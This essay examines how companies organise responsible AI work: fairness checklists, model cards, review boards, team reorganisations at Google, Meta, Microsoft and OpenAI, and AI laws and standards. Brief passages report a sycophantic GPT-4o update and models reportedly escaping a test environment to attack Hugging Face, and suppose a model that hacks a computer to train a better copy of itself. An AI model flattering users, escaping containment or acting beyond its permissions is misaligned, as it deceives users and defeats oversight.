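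A boundary object has to be open to several readings but stable enough that everyone recognises it as the same thing. It is attractive to a large company because it lets people cooperate before they agree. This is also a danger, because people may sign the same document without noticing that they disagree about what it means. *AI LEGO* makes the related point that such objects need continuing work to stay useful. The table lists five possible boundary objects and how their readers' interests may differ.

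| Document | Who writes it or fills it in | Who reads it | What readers may want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness checklist | Product manager, with help from data scientists | Product team, sometimes reviewers | The team wants a list of tasks; reviewers want evidence that someone did them |
| Model card | The people who built the model | Other engineers, customers, policy staff | Engineers want to know whether they can reuse the model; policy staff want facts they can repeat outside |
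| Impact assessment | Engineers and product manager | Champions, central reviewers, lawyers | The team wants permission to continue; lawyers want early warning of a legal risk |
| AI LEGO plan | AI developer | Product manager and designer | The developer wants a plan to build from; the others look for choices that could cause harm |
| Model Spec | OpenAI | Trainers, policy staff, the public | Trainers want to know which answer is better; the public wants to know what to expect |

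### Fairness checklists

Checklists have a mixed record in other fields. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes how airline pilots skipped or bundled checklist items when they thought other checks covered the same ground. Checklist misuse contributed to a series of crashes in the 1980s. Later research found that the lists were only part of the problem, because airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures.

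A pilot's checklist mostly contains actions that experts have already agreed on, but fairness work has few such actions. Madaio and colleagues therefore drew more on structural engineering, where a checklist can confirm that the right people have met and discussed the risks. They developed their fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies through 14 interviews and 27 workshops. Participants stuck notes on the draft items, marked the easy and difficult ones with coloured dots, and discussed storyboards of how a team might use the list.

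The checklist covers six stages of a product's life, from first idea to changes after launch. Teams examine their plans for possible harms and define their own fairness criteria. The checklist contains no thresholds, because participants feared that teams would game them. They also worried that a list would make fairness look like simple compliance, but they thought a formal step would protect people who raise concerns. One participant said that without a checkpoint, the only way to raise a problem was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel".

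However, because the checklist sets no thresholds, a product manager who wants to launch the hiring tool can truthfully tick "define fairness criteria" after choosing the one test that the tool passes. The checklist ensures that the team discusses the criteria, but whoever has the most influence decides the outcome.

Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, later asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the checklist to their own work. Three had already used it. Most thought a product or program manager should adapt it, with data scientists' help, because these managers already handled compliance. Some would have added rules for their own field, such as US law on medical privacy. One loved a question about whom a system would give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to ask what they were supposed to do about it.

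Adapting the list was itself useful. A participant who managed data scientists said that discussing the checklist early gave the team a shorthand for later. When someone asked why race was in a model, the team could point back to its decision to include race to measure unequal effects. The shared document helped prevent a misunderstanding, since a lawyer who didn't know the reason could easily take the variable as a sign of discrimination.

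But nobody clearly owned the checklist. Participants were unsure who should decide whether a team had completed an item well enough, or which items mattered most. The two studies show what practitioners would want from a checklist and how a team might begin to use one, but neither tracked whether products built with the checklist were fairer.

### Model cards and impact assessments

Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents that describe what a trained model is for, what it isn't for, how its makers tested it, and how well it performs for different groups of people. The people who built the model normally write the card. Its readers can be engineers in another department, customers, or policy staff preparing for a meeting with a regulator.

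An accurate card can still omit what one of these readers needs. Suppose the card for the hiring tool lists the tool's invitation rates as 80 percent for qualified applicants and 10 percent for unqualified ones in both groups. A data scientist can see that the tool meets equalised odds, but a lawyer can't calculate the selection-rate ratio from those figures, because it also depends on how many applicants in each group are qualified. Adding a row with the share of each group that the tool invites would show the lawyer the gap in selection rates.

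There is little evidence on whether model cards close the gap between teams, and most of it concerns whether people fill them in or talk about them. One research team built an extension for data scientists' programming software that nudges them to complete the cards, especially the sections on ethics. Nahar and colleagues warn that nudges may produce an initial burst of activity without lasting change. Value Cards, a teaching toolkit that combines model cards with a checklist and descriptions of affected people, has helped groups discuss a model's social effects.

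Copying an old document can also carry its gaps into a new one. Madaio and colleagues recount a case involving data cards, the dataset equivalent of model cards. A team documented one dataset with a data card template, then modified that template for another dataset that seemed similar. The earlier version lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the second dataset. Someone who read only the finished card would have had little reason to suspect anything was missing.

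Impact assessments are written earlier than model cards and cover a whole product. For each fairness goal in Microsoft's template, a team names the people the system could affect and explains how it might affect particular groups. If a goal doesn't apply, the team writes "N/A". That option is sensible in a form that must suit many products, but it also makes it easy for a busy or sceptical team to skip the analysis.

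Participants in the sticky stories experiment filled in two of this template's fairness goals, so the experiment is also a small test of the template. In the first task, with only the form to guide them, six of the 29 left the harms section blank. One participant initially said that the goal on stereotyping didn't apply to his system. After reading a story that reminded him of his wife's home country, he added harms under that goal. The form was the same in both tasks, so a blank or an "N/A" can mean either that the product is safe or that the person hasn't thought hard enough about harms, and a reviewer who sees only the finished form can't tell which.

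Laws can require such documents, but a requirement alone doesn't make teams think carefully about them. When a champion or reviewer questions the "N/A" entries, the team at least has to justify them. A company could also measure something closer to safety by recording how often an assessment leads a team to change a product, and whether the form had listed the harms that later appeared.

### AI LEGO

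AI LEGO is a web tool for finding problems before anyone builds a model. A developer lays out a plan as a series of linked blocks, one for each stage, such as defining the task, constructing the dataset and testing. Each block has a prompt to help the developer explain their choices in ordinary language. A product manager or designer then goes through the blocks with a matching set of questions. In the full version, they can also create personas, imaginary people whom the product might affect, and a language model describes how each might react to the plan.

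The AI LEGO tool is based on interviews with eight practitioners, who found existing documents too technical or too scattered. Its makers then tested it on 18 people in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer who didn't know each other. The developers wrote plans for AI systems taken from real incidents, with the names removed. The product managers and designers separately searched the plans for choices that could cause harm. They used three formats: Google Docs with a standard table for listing harms, a simpler version of AI LEGO without personas, and the full version.

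On average they found 1.9 problems with Google Docs, 3.7 with the simpler version and 5.6 with the full one. Two researchers, who didn't know which format had produced each problem, rated the harms from AI LEGO as more likely to occur. They found no significant difference in severity. (This is the opposite emphasis to the sticky stories, which aim for severe harms.)

About half of the improvement came from the blocks and questions, and half from the personas. Only the first half is clearly due to better communication between functions. The personas helped people think of more harms, but a language model supplied the extra perspective, and two participants questioned how realistic it was. If a product manager asks an imaginary job applicant about the hiring tool, the answer may repeat common assumptions and miss what real applicants with career gaps experience.

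The experiment tested how well a written plan could be passed from one function to another. The three members of a team never worked on it together, so nobody had to persuade the developer that a problem was real or ask for a delay to fix it. Strangers in a one-hour session also have no promotion or launch date at stake. AI LEGO therefore looks promising for Carlile's syntactic and semantic boundaries but remains untested at the pragmatic one. Because the scenarios came from real incidents, a further study could usefully test which format helps people find the harm that actually happened.

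### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, has unusually varied readers. Trainers, who help teach a model by judging its answers, need to know which of two answers is better. Policy staff need wording they can explain to a government. Members of the public may want to know whether a chatbot has malfunctioned or done what its maker intended.

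These needs conflict. Trainers benefit from detailed rules and examples, because two people can apply them in the same way. Most other readers probably want something short and stable. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of the detailed guidance on style. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

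As a boundary object, the new version is probably easier for outsiders to understand but harder for different teams to apply consistently. A policy specialist could defend "care" to almost any audience, while two trainers could disagree about whether it is more caring to comfort a distressed user or to contradict them. OpenAI may be right that a long rulebook can't cover every case, but its trainers and testers will still need working definitions. If those are kept in separate internal documents, people in other functions may never see them.

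OpenAI's published rule against sycophancy did not prevent the launch of a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, because nobody had turned the rule into a measurement that counted in the launch decision.

The Spec is public, whereas Meta's chatbot rules were internal until a reporter obtained them. A company that knows outsiders will read its rules has a strong reason to check them first, but it could also be tempted to keep awkward details in other documents.

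OpenAI could test the Spec as a shared document by giving the same 100 chatbot answers to trainers, policy staff and ordinary users, and counting how often they agree on which answers break it. High agreement would mean the three groups understand the text the same way. To learn whether the product is safer, OpenAI would also have to measure whether its models break the Spec less often over time in real use.

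## Where should the responsible AI team sit, and who can stop a launch?

Advocates and checklists can alert a manager to a problem, but someone still has to decide whether to launch the product. A company partly settles who decides when it chooses where its RAI staff work. Their position affects how early they hear about a product and whether their own boss needs it to launch on time. Large technology companies have used at least five arrangements, and several have switched within a few years.

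### Five designs

| Design | Who reports to whom | What the team sees | Can it block a release? | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central office | Its head reports to the general counsel or another executive outside product | Assessments from every product team, often after the main choices | Often, for sensitive products | Its rules are too general, and it hears about problems late |
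| Specialists in product teams | Each reports to a product or engineering manager | One product's plans, data and test results, from the start | Rarely | Their own boss overrules them, and nobody compares products |
| Hub with champions | Champions report to product managers, the hub to a senior executive | What champions notice and pass on | The hub sometimes can; champions usually can't | Champions lack time, or keep bad news within the team |
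| Cross-functional review board | Members keep their own bosses; the chairs answer to senior executives | Documents that teams submit | Varies from advice only to a binding vote | It meets too late, or members defer to one another |
| Team inside research or policy | The head of research, or of public policy | In research, how models work; in policy, what governments and the public want | Rarely in research; varies in policy | Findings don't reach products, or the host department's interests shape them |

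Most large companies mix these designs. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is part of the company's legal and policy side, and its champions work in the engineering groups. Microsoft also has Aether, a committee of researchers and engineers that has advised on difficult questions since 2017, and a Responsible AI Council, which Microsoft's president and chief technology officer led jointly in 2024. If the product manager of the hiring tool rejected a requirement from the central office, the council would be a natural place to settle the dispute, because those two executives have authority over the lawyers and the engineers.

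Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018. Its first head initially reported to the chief equality officer, so she didn't depend on a product manager for her job. The office advises product teams and helps write rules on what customers may do with the software. In 2019 Salesforce barred customers from using its software to sell certain semi-automatic weapons to the public, which shows that a company with such an office will sometimes give up revenue. But restricting customers is probably easier than stopping a product that the company's own engineers have spent a year building.

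IBM's AI Ethics Board combines a review board with something like a network of champions. Its members come from several functions. Staff in each business unit, called focal points, look at proposals first and send the riskier ones to the board. In 2020 the board turned down a client who wanted facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings, according to the Reuters report that described Google's vote on lending. It decided that manual checks would be sufficient and less intrusive. The focal points save the board a lot of time, but they also decide which proposals it sees.

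### What review boards can decide

Companies rarely publish how often their review boards refuse anything, so interviews are one of the few ways to find out how much power these boards have. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people between July and September 2023, eight from industry and the rest from universities, government and nonprofits. The researchers chose people who worked with AI or data science themselves over executives, who might know the official procedure but not how it worked in practice.

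Eight of the 17 people in Hadley and colleagues' study worked with some kind of review board, including everyone from the health and finance sectors but only one of the five from the technology sector. The table summarises their responses.

| Board | What it reviews | How members join | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Documentation | They volunteer | It has no power to decide |
| Government | Projects selected by risk | They volunteer | It has no power to decide |
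| Health, first | Everything | They volunteer | Majority vote |
| Health, second | Documentation | They volunteer | Unanimous vote |
| Health, third | Everything | It is part of their job | The co-chairs decide |
| Health, fourth | Whatever developers ask it to review | They volunteer | It has no power to decide |
| Finance, two boards | Everything, in a way that depends on risk | It is part of their job | Consensus |

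The boards in this table that can approve or refuse a project tend to be those that review every project and those whose members serve as part of their job. All four boards that review everything have this power, compared with one of the other four. All three boards whose members serve as part of their job have it, compared with two of the five that rely on volunteers. Eight boards are far too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense, because an organisation that wants a board to stop projects has to give its members time for the work and make sure that projects can't avoid review.

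The technology board looks weak on every count. It had to include at least one member with a technical background and one with a background in the social side of technology. Members were volunteers who read documentation when a release came up and couldn't refuse anything. A board like this could tell the hiring tool's product manager about the 0.73 selection-rate ratio if the documents included it, but would be unlikely to find out that engineers had deleted the borderline cases before testing.

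Volunteers in at least one organisation also put their main jobs first, and a participant there found it hard to get timely reviews as a result. Two others had more volunteers than they needed. Boards with 12 or more members sometimes gave reviews to subcommittees of three or four, which is quicker but means fewer functions are represented in each review.

The voting rule can greatly change how many products are refused. Suppose five members each have an independent 20 percent chance of objecting to a product. They will refuse about 6 percent of products if approval needs a majority, and 67 percent if it needs a unanimous vote. Real members influence each other, so the true gap would be smaller, but only a unanimous rule lets the lone employment lawyer block a product that her four colleagues support.

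Half of the boards had no measure of their success, or hadn't chosen one yet. One finance board used the absence of public failures, which could reflect good reviews or just luck. A health board counted the problems it caught before release. That is more informative, though the count could also rise because developers had become careless.

Seven interviewees whose organisations had no board thought one was promising, including three in technology. Only one disagreed, because their organisation was small. Hadley and colleagues concluded that boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, and that they work best when leaders support them and they are linked to existing checks. They found that tension with profit was the greatest obstacle. However, they recruited some participants at a conference on fairness and did not measure any products, so although the study is good evidence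 about how boards operate, it is much weaker evidence that boards prevent harm.

### What it takes to stop a launch

Reviewers can't block a release they don't know about. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, but later confirmed that it had used an early version. The board had the right experts, but a product team could release software to users without the board's review.

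The default when nobody makes a decision also matters. If the hiring tool can't ship until a reviewer signs off, it is delayed when the reviewer is ill, but if it ships unless someone objects by Friday, it goes out without that person's review. A company with hundreds of small changes a month may reasonably choose the second rule for most of them, but it is a poor rule for a tool that decides who gets an interview.

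Reviewers can usually be overruled, so it helps outsiders to know who has that power. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of staff recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, then makes the decision, which the board of directors can reverse. In 2024, OpenAI also gave a board committee the authority to delay a release. The staff who know most about the tests can therefore only advise against a launch. The directors can prevent one, but they depend on what those staff and their managers tell them.

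This is normal, because a company's leaders have to be able to settle disputes. But responsibility can get lost as decisions are passed up, much as it did among the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) points out that even the ethicists and social scientists whose job is to deal with wider harms may only advise, with no real say in decisions. It recommends a concrete division of labour. For the hiring tool, this could be as simple as requiring one named executive to either accept the reviewers' advice or explain in writing why not.

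### Microsoft and Meta move the work to product teams

In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team, which had helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles to particular products. The team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere in the company, leaving about seven. Around that time a senior manager told the team that executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly, and that more of the work would move into the product teams.

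Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had added people working on the subject there and in product teams, so the closure doesn't show that it spent less on responsible AI overall. But the closure removed the people who connected the central office to product teams. A former member of the closed team told Platformer that staff would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the team's job had been to show them. Central offices typically have this weakness, and Microsoft had to rely more on champions and specialists to make up for it.

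Meta took a similar step in November 2023. The Information reported that it had split up its Responsible AI team, which had grown out of Quiñonero's group at Facebook, and sent most members to its generative AI product team and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe AI and that the staff would support this work across the company. Business Insider had earlier reported that the team had lost many people to layoffs and had little autonomy, because its proposals had to go through long negotiations with other teams. Splitting the team may therefore have reduced its independence only a little.

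NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of products' risks to privacy and society. Reviewers previously had to approve an important change before it could go out. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, and an AI system would usually reply at once with the risks it had found and the requirements for launch. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, but not by default.

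Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated issues. NPR found that the company was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the organisation that ran these reviews.

Automation could help with the silo problem, because software can give every product team the same advice on the first day, so that no team has to wait for a lawyer. But the advice depends on how the team answers a questionnaire. A team that doesn't know its hiring tool penalises career gaps won't mention them. An experienced reviewer who has seen the same fault in another product might ask about them anyway. An AI reviewer could perhaps learn to do this too, if Meta let it examine the product as well as the questionnaire.

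### Google moves its teams back and forth

Google's Ethical AI team worked inside its research division, under Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but Gebru said she had been fired. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. That same week it put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, to stabilise them, as Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*. Croak was a vice president of engineering, and *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes her new group as a centre of expertise in responsible AI.

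A team in a research division can usually investigate what it likes and has no launch deadlines. But the dispute over Gebru's paper shows that a team independent of product managers is still subject to the company's control. Google was building large language models, and research managers could decide whether a paper criticising them was published under Google's name. The team also couldn't block a product. Croak's appointment gave the researchers a more senior representative, but they stayed in the research division.

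Google's Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed products, sat in the compliance office of global affairs, the division that also contains the company's public policy staff. The team, which Jen Gennai set up in 2018, checked projects against Google's AI principles and included specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The hardest cases went to more senior executives. The team completed more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard, according to the news site OODA Loop's summary of reporting by WIRED. That is about two every working day, so most reviews can't have been long unless the team was large.

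At Google, the researchers who understood the models didn't control releases, and the reviewers who checked releases worked in a different division. In January 2024 Gennai left her post. Google moved 90 percent of her team to trust and safety, which was also in global affairs, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Some employees wondered whether Google still meant to keep its AI promises.

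Three months later, Google moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google wrote in *Building for our AI future* that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined trust and safety, where Google was spending more on testing. Google announced the move two months after Gemini's image generator failed, which may or may not have influenced the decision.

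In 2026 Google planned to move people in the opposite direction. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen an internal email, reported in August that about 90 people in DeepMind's AI responsibility unit would move to global affairs. The unit tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Google turned down some who asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, according to a summary in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

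Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. In 2024 it had wanted these staff closer to the people who build models, and in 2026 it wanted them closer to one another. Both aims are sensible, but moving staff closer to one group often moves them away from the other. It is unclear how many of the 90 were in the teams Google moved in 2024.

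The new plan followed *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), a message about changes to DeepMind's teams that Google published on 5 August. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the move was due in early September and that staff also worried they would find it harder to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* described similar fears. These reports appeared before the move was due, so they can't confirm that it took place. They also largely repeat the Wall Street Journal, so the four reports should count as one piece of evidence.

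Much would depend on details that aren't public. If the weapons testers keep their access to unreleased models and can still talk to the engineers every day, a new boss may change little. If they have to ask DeepMind for each model, they will see less, and later. Global affairs has the advantage of having no product to launch, but its public policy staff try to persuade governments that Google's AI is safe, so a finding that a new model could help someone make a weapon would be awkward for them. Facebook had a similar arrangement when its head of lobbying also oversaw content policy.

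### OpenAI closes and splits its safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work more often than most companies. In May 2024, after both leaders of its Superalignment team left, it broke up the team, which had been studying how to control AI systems much more capable than people. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. In February 2026 it closed its small Mission Alignment team, which had explained the company's mission to staff and the public.

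These three teams did different jobs, and none was mainly responsible for approving releases. OpenAI generally moved the remaining staff to other teams, so counting closed teams exaggerates how much work stopped. The moves were still disruptive, because Ali and colleagues found that RAI staff often depend on personal relationships that a reorganisation breaks.

The changes in July 2026 were closer to the release process. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. WIRED first reported the memo. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was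 leaving. His work had included training methods and tests for dangerous capabilities.

In *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen (2026) described Heidecke's role as passing to the executive in charge of research and safety. According to Stan, the job remained separate, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. The difference matters because, in Stan's account, someone still works only on safety but reports to an executive who is also responsible for research.

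Putting one executive in charge of both safety and research could work well. Researchers decide how to train a model, so a safety specialist who works with them can suggest a different training method long before anyone writes a launch form. The executive can also order the change without negotiating with another department. But suppose tests on a nearly finished model show a serious danger that will take three months to fix. Separate heads of safety and research might argue the case in front of the chief executive. A single head may weigh the danger against the delay alone and report only the conclusion.

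A month later, a dispute arose over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity had gone to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI called the change streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

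An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now "our head of safety". The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

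Both sides agree that separate leaders are responsible for separate risks. They disagree about whether those leaders and their staff still form a team, which is partly a dispute over the word "team". It would help to know whether they share a budget and meet to compare results, and who writes the overall judgement on a new model. Constantin concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. By OpenAI's account, Jain could have it, but she also runs other safety work. Reporting to the head of safety may not be new, since Heidecke's job already covered preparedness tests.

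An overall judgement matters because the risks can combine. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving AI systems might pass both leaders' tests, yet be able to break into a computer and train a better version of itself there. Someone testing only for hacking has no particular reason to look for this combination.

### Early influence against independence

People who want to embed RAI staff in product or research teams argue that these teams make their most important choices early and seldom write them down. On the hiring tool, an embedded specialist could question the use of unbroken employment in the second week, when replacing it would take an engineer an afternoon. A review board might not learn about it until launch. Conway's law also supports embedding, since specialists who help design a product are less likely to end up adding a warning label to it.

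Embedded specialists also hear things that nobody would write on a form, such as an engineer's remark over lunch that the test data looked odd. Colleagues who see them as helpful will ask them for advice sooner. These advantages probably explain why Google and OpenAI, which can afford large independent teams, have both wanted safety staff near the people who build models.

One argument for independence is the one already made about reviewers who report to a product manager. Embedded specialists may also come to share the team's view of the product without any pressure, because they have worked on it for a year and want it to succeed. The ethicists Schiff and colleagues describe have the opposite problem, because they advise from outside and have no real say.

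Embedded specialists who each review one product can also miss a problem that arises only when products are used together. Suppose an employer uses three of the company's tools to decide who sees a job advert, who gets an interview and who is hired. Each tool has a selection-rate ratio of 0.90, above the 0.80 guideline, and its specialist approves it. If the same group does worse at every stage, the ratios multiply and the whole process has a ratio of 0.73, which is below the guideline, but only someone who can see all three tools will notice.

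The choice between embedded specialists and a central office looks less stark if the specialists can pass information to the office. Suppose a company's products contain 100 serious problems. Embedded specialists learn of 80 and persuade their managers to fix half, which makes 40. A central office that relies on paperwork learns of only 40 but can get 90 percent of them fixed, which makes 36. If the specialists reported every refusal to the office, it could get another 36 problems fixed, for a total of 76. If their managers discouraged this and they reported only 10 refusals, the total would be 49. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that most of the benefit of having both designs comes from specialists being able to take a manager's refusal to the central office.

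A company can protect responsible AI specialists in product teams by giving them a second boss in the central office who decides their pay and promotion. But product staff may then see the specialists as inspectors and stop telling them about odd test data. No arrangement completely solves this, because a specialist can't promise a team confidentiality and also report its mistakes.

A partial solution is to give the two jobs to different people. Many banks use three lines of defence, in which business units manage their own risks, a separate risk group checks their work, and internal auditors check both. Hadley and colleagues suggest that firms that already work this way may find it easier to extend their checks to AI. For the hiring tool, an embedded specialist would help engineers find a better measure of experience, and a reviewer with a different boss would test the result and decide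 whether it could ship. This needs more staff than most RAI teams have. Banks pay for it partly because regulators examine how they control their risks. A technology company without that pressure can merge the two jobs in its next reorganisation.

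## Do laws and standards make the functions work together?

A company can't remove a legal duty by reorganising its teams. Outside rules can counter silos by giving the functions common terms, or by requiring a document or test that no single function can produce. Common terms mainly address misunderstanding. A required document or test can also change incentives, because a product manager who ignores the responsible AI team may leave the company without something it has to file.

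### Three definitions of risk

Lawyers, engineers and sales staff who mean different things by "risk" could agree to use one of several published definitions. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 on how an organisation should manage its AI work, and a company can pay an outside body to certify that it complies. The EU AI Act is binding law.

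| Document | What "risk" means | What an engineer must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | The probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, good or bad | How much harm is tolerable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The effect of uncertainty, good or bad | Whose objectives count, and how much |
| EU AI Act | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How to measure severity, and how much risk may remain |

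NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) adapts its definition of risk from an older ISO standard. An engineer using it could record both that the hiring tool turns away 80 of group B's 400 qualified applicants and that it saves recruiters time. The framework sets no risk tolerance, so it can't be used on its own to decide whether 80 is too many. NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance where no guideline exists. It also concedes that the framework alone won't provide the right incentives. NIST is revising the framework.

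ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk broadly, using the wording common to ISO's management standards. A late launch is as much a risk as an unfair rejection under this definition, since both affect something the company wants. The standard separately requires an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, which includes the applicants. But the engineer still needs colleagues to decide how much an applicant's lost interview should weigh against a lost customer.

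The EU definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers only harm. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that the Act also refers to risks to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgement, even though the definition looks like something an engineer could calculate. An engineer can use test data to estimate a 20 percent chance that the tool rejects a qualified applicant, but the data will not show how severe it is to lose an interview because of a career gap.

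The Act also uses "risk" for a legal category. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers, from prohibited uses to largely unregulated ones, and *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the duties attached to a system depend on its tier. Many uses in employment are high-risk. Engineers who halved the hiring tool's errors would lower its risk in the first sense, but the tool would stay in the high-risk category and would not get a lighter review.

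Any of these definitions would still improve the launch form that has one box for "risk", but a company that follows all three documents has to state which meaning each of its forms uses.

California, New York and Illinois use a much narrower term, "catastrophic risk". It means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Engineers and lawyers can work with these numbers, but the definition covers only one of the three kinds of safety work described earlier. It doesn't cover the hiring tool rejecting qualified applicants, however many it rejects.

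### Outputs that need several functions

The table lists the main duties and their dates. The state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of these developers must report incidents and publish a report with each new model. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, in Illinois, pay for an audit.

| Rule | Start | What a company must produce |
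|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Systems that meet requirements on data, transparency, human oversight and robustness |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |
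| Illinois SB 315 | 2027, with the framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| White House commitments (voluntary) | 31 December 2026 | An internal safety team and an outside auditor |

The EU duties would apply to the hiring tool. No single function can meet the requirement for human oversight alone, for instance. Engineers have to build a way for recruiters to overrule a ranking, designers have to make sure recruiters notice it, and support staff have to explain it to customers. A lawyer then has to judge whether the result is good enough.

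But the company now has longer to do this, because an amendment postponed the high-risk duties six days before they were due on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and credit now have until December 2027. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation Has Been Published* gives a date of August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

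The same amendment may help with an old dispute between lawyers and data scientists. It extends the legal basis under EU privacy law for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A data scientist who wants to test the hiring tool for racial bias can now cite a rule, rather than a research paper, to a cautious lawyer.

The three state laws are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template, so staff in different functions can learn one set of terms for all three states. The wording still differs slightly. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, and California only how it "approaches" it, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks required in the two states identical. An engineer would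 probably miss this difference, which a lawyer would notice.

A framework must cover how the company sets danger thresholds, how it reviews test results before releasing a model, and how it makes sure staff follow these procedures. It must also explain how the company incorporates national and international standards. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as examples, so terms from voluntary standards can enter a document that the company must legally follow.

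A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague. "Two named researchers will approve each model" is useful to an engineer but easy to break, so lawyers might prefer "Appropriate staff will review each model", which is almost impossible to break but gives the engineer no useful guidance. New York's demand for detail discourages such vagueness, though how much depends on how strictly the state enforces it.

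Two provisions deal more directly with authority. In California, a large developer must give staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations of the law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which requires the company to share these disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing. A product manager therefore can't keep such a warning from the board. But the channel covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act, so a data scientist worried about the 0.73 selection-rate ratio would need another channel.

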